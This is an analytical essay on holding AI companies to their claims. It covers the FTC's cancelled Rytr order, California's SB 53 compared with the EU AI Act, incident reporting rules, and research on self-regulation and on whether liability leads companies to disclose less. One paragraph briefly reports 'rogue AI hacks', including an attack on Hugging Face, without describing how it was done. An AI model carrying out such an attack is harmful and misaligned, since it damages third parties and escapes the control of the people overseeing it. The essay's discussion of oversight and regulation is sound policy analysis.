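In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order it had made a year earlier against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. The complaint alleged that Rytr's tool could generate detailed fake reviews, and the order banned the company from offering a service that wrote reviews. The FTC's new leadership concluded that the complaint didn't describe a violation of the law, because it didn't show that anyone had published a false review written with the tool. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* adds that the ban unduly burdened AI innovation.

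Cancelling the Rytr order does little to protect companies that exaggerate, because the case wasn't about Rytr's claims for its own product. The FTC said it would continue to act against companies that deceive customers about what their AI can do, and cited its case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" and paid $193,000. The same leadership that cancelled the Rytr order also finalised the Workado order in 2025 and the "Active Listening" orders in 2026.

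The Rytr decision does show that a later administration can remove an order. In its AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review all its final orders and seek to change any that unduly burden AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the decision as the first result of that review. A company under a 20-year order may now hope it will end sooner, which reduces the expected penalty. Fines already paid are a more reliable deterrent. In *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, the law firm Hogan Lovells expects the FTC to require evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair. That would affect cases about harmful products more than cases about false advertising.

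### New transparency laws in California and Europe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to publish a report when they release a new model. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bars the largest developers from making false statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A company can therefore face legal liability for falsely claiming to keep safety commitments that were once voluntary.

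The EU's AI Act has its own rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who must comply | Developers of the most powerful models, with the most duties for those with revenue above $500 million | All providers of general-purpose models, with extra safety duties for the most powerful |
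| Safety information | Companies publish frameworks and model reports | Mostly goes to the regulator |
| False statements | Banned in public statements about catastrophic risk | Fines for misleading answers to the regulator's requests |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces | State attorney general | European Commission |

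California's penalties are small for companies of this size. If a false statement about safety earned a developer $30 million, a single $1 million penalty wouldn't deter it even if the state was certain to find out. The EU could fine a company with €10 billion in revenue up to €300 million, which would deter a false statement worth €30 million if the chance of a fine was above 10%. An earlier draft of the Californian law had a maximum penalty of $10 million, and the California Assembly's analysis records the cut to $1 million. Only the attorney general can bring a case, according to McGuireWoods (2025), so customers and competitors can't sue under the act.

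California's ban on false safety claims covers only catastrophic risk, roughly an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so it doesn't apply to false promises about parental alerts or accuracy. In Europe, false statements to the public mostly fall under general consumer law instead of the AI Act. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and test models itself, so it can check company claims that outsiders can't. But if the Commission keeps the results confidential, buyers may not learn of a problem until it announces a fine.

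Developers in California must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in danger. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the threshold for a report. Lawmakers had narrowed some reportable categories to incidents that cause actual harm. The attorney general sued over the attack under the older Unfair Competition Law and doesn't appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53.

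Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies, in which companies disclose what they do and the government checks it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. California's planned annual summaries of incidents will be anonymous, so readers won't be able to compare them with any one company's statements. The value of the approach therefore depends on how much the government checks.

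### Do companies keep promises when regulators are watching?

The best evidence on this point comes from air pollution regulation. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had reported their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency and committed to policing themselves in return for lower penalties. Short and Toffel compared how well these facilities kept that commitment.

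Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement. Surveillance levels weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between facilities could explain part of the result.

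For AI, this suggests that regulators' routine attention may matter more than the occasional large lawsuit. It also suggests that pledges made during a scandal may achieve little, since companies often make them to avoid new laws. California's act gives regulators more to watch, but the state would need staff to read the frameworks and compare them with what companies do.

### Does liability teach companies to say less?

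A company can avoid liability for false claims by making fewer claims. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an article on the online forum LessWrong, raised this objection to California's ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk. The commenter argued that any statement about catastrophic risk might turn out to violate the ban, so a company's staff may be safest avoiding the subject, including in interviews.

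Research on company disclosures gives this objection some support. *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) examined 827 securities lawsuits over disclosures and found that companies gave investors less information after they were sued. Companies in trouble might have said less anyway, but Bourveau, Lou and Wang reached a similar conclusion in 2018 by comparing US states that, at different times, made one type of shareholder lawsuit harder to bring. After the change, companies in those states issued more earnings forecasts and wrote longer explanations of their results.

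Fear of lawsuits can also make companies disclose bad news sooner. In *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994), Skinner found that companies warned investors before about 25% of very disappointing earnings announcements, compared with less than 10% of other earnings announcements. Shareholders can sue a company for hiding bad news, while withholding a hopeful forecast carries little risk.

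If a developer stops publishing its scores on voluntary safety tests, nobody can sue it for a false score, and most laws don't require it to publish one. A California act tries to prevent this by requiring the largest developers to publish a framework and model reports, so failing to publish can also break the law. The act exempts statements that companies make in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances, which protects staff who discuss risks honestly and turn out to be wrong.

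A company can still meet a general duty to publish with vague statements. Google DeepMind had already replaced a numerical example in its safety framework with a vaguer phrase, although no one has shown that legal risk was the reason. Lawmakers could make vague reporting harder by specifying what companies must report, such as how often a chatbot names a hotline in a standard set of crisis conversations.

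Liability can help customers by discouraging misleading claims. Workado's customers would have been better informed if fear of a lawsuit had stopped the company from advertising 98.3% accuracy. But the same fear can lead companies to withhold results that are true and useful. Regulators can reduce that risk by targeting claims made without evidence, and by not penalising companies that publish their methods and later correct an error.
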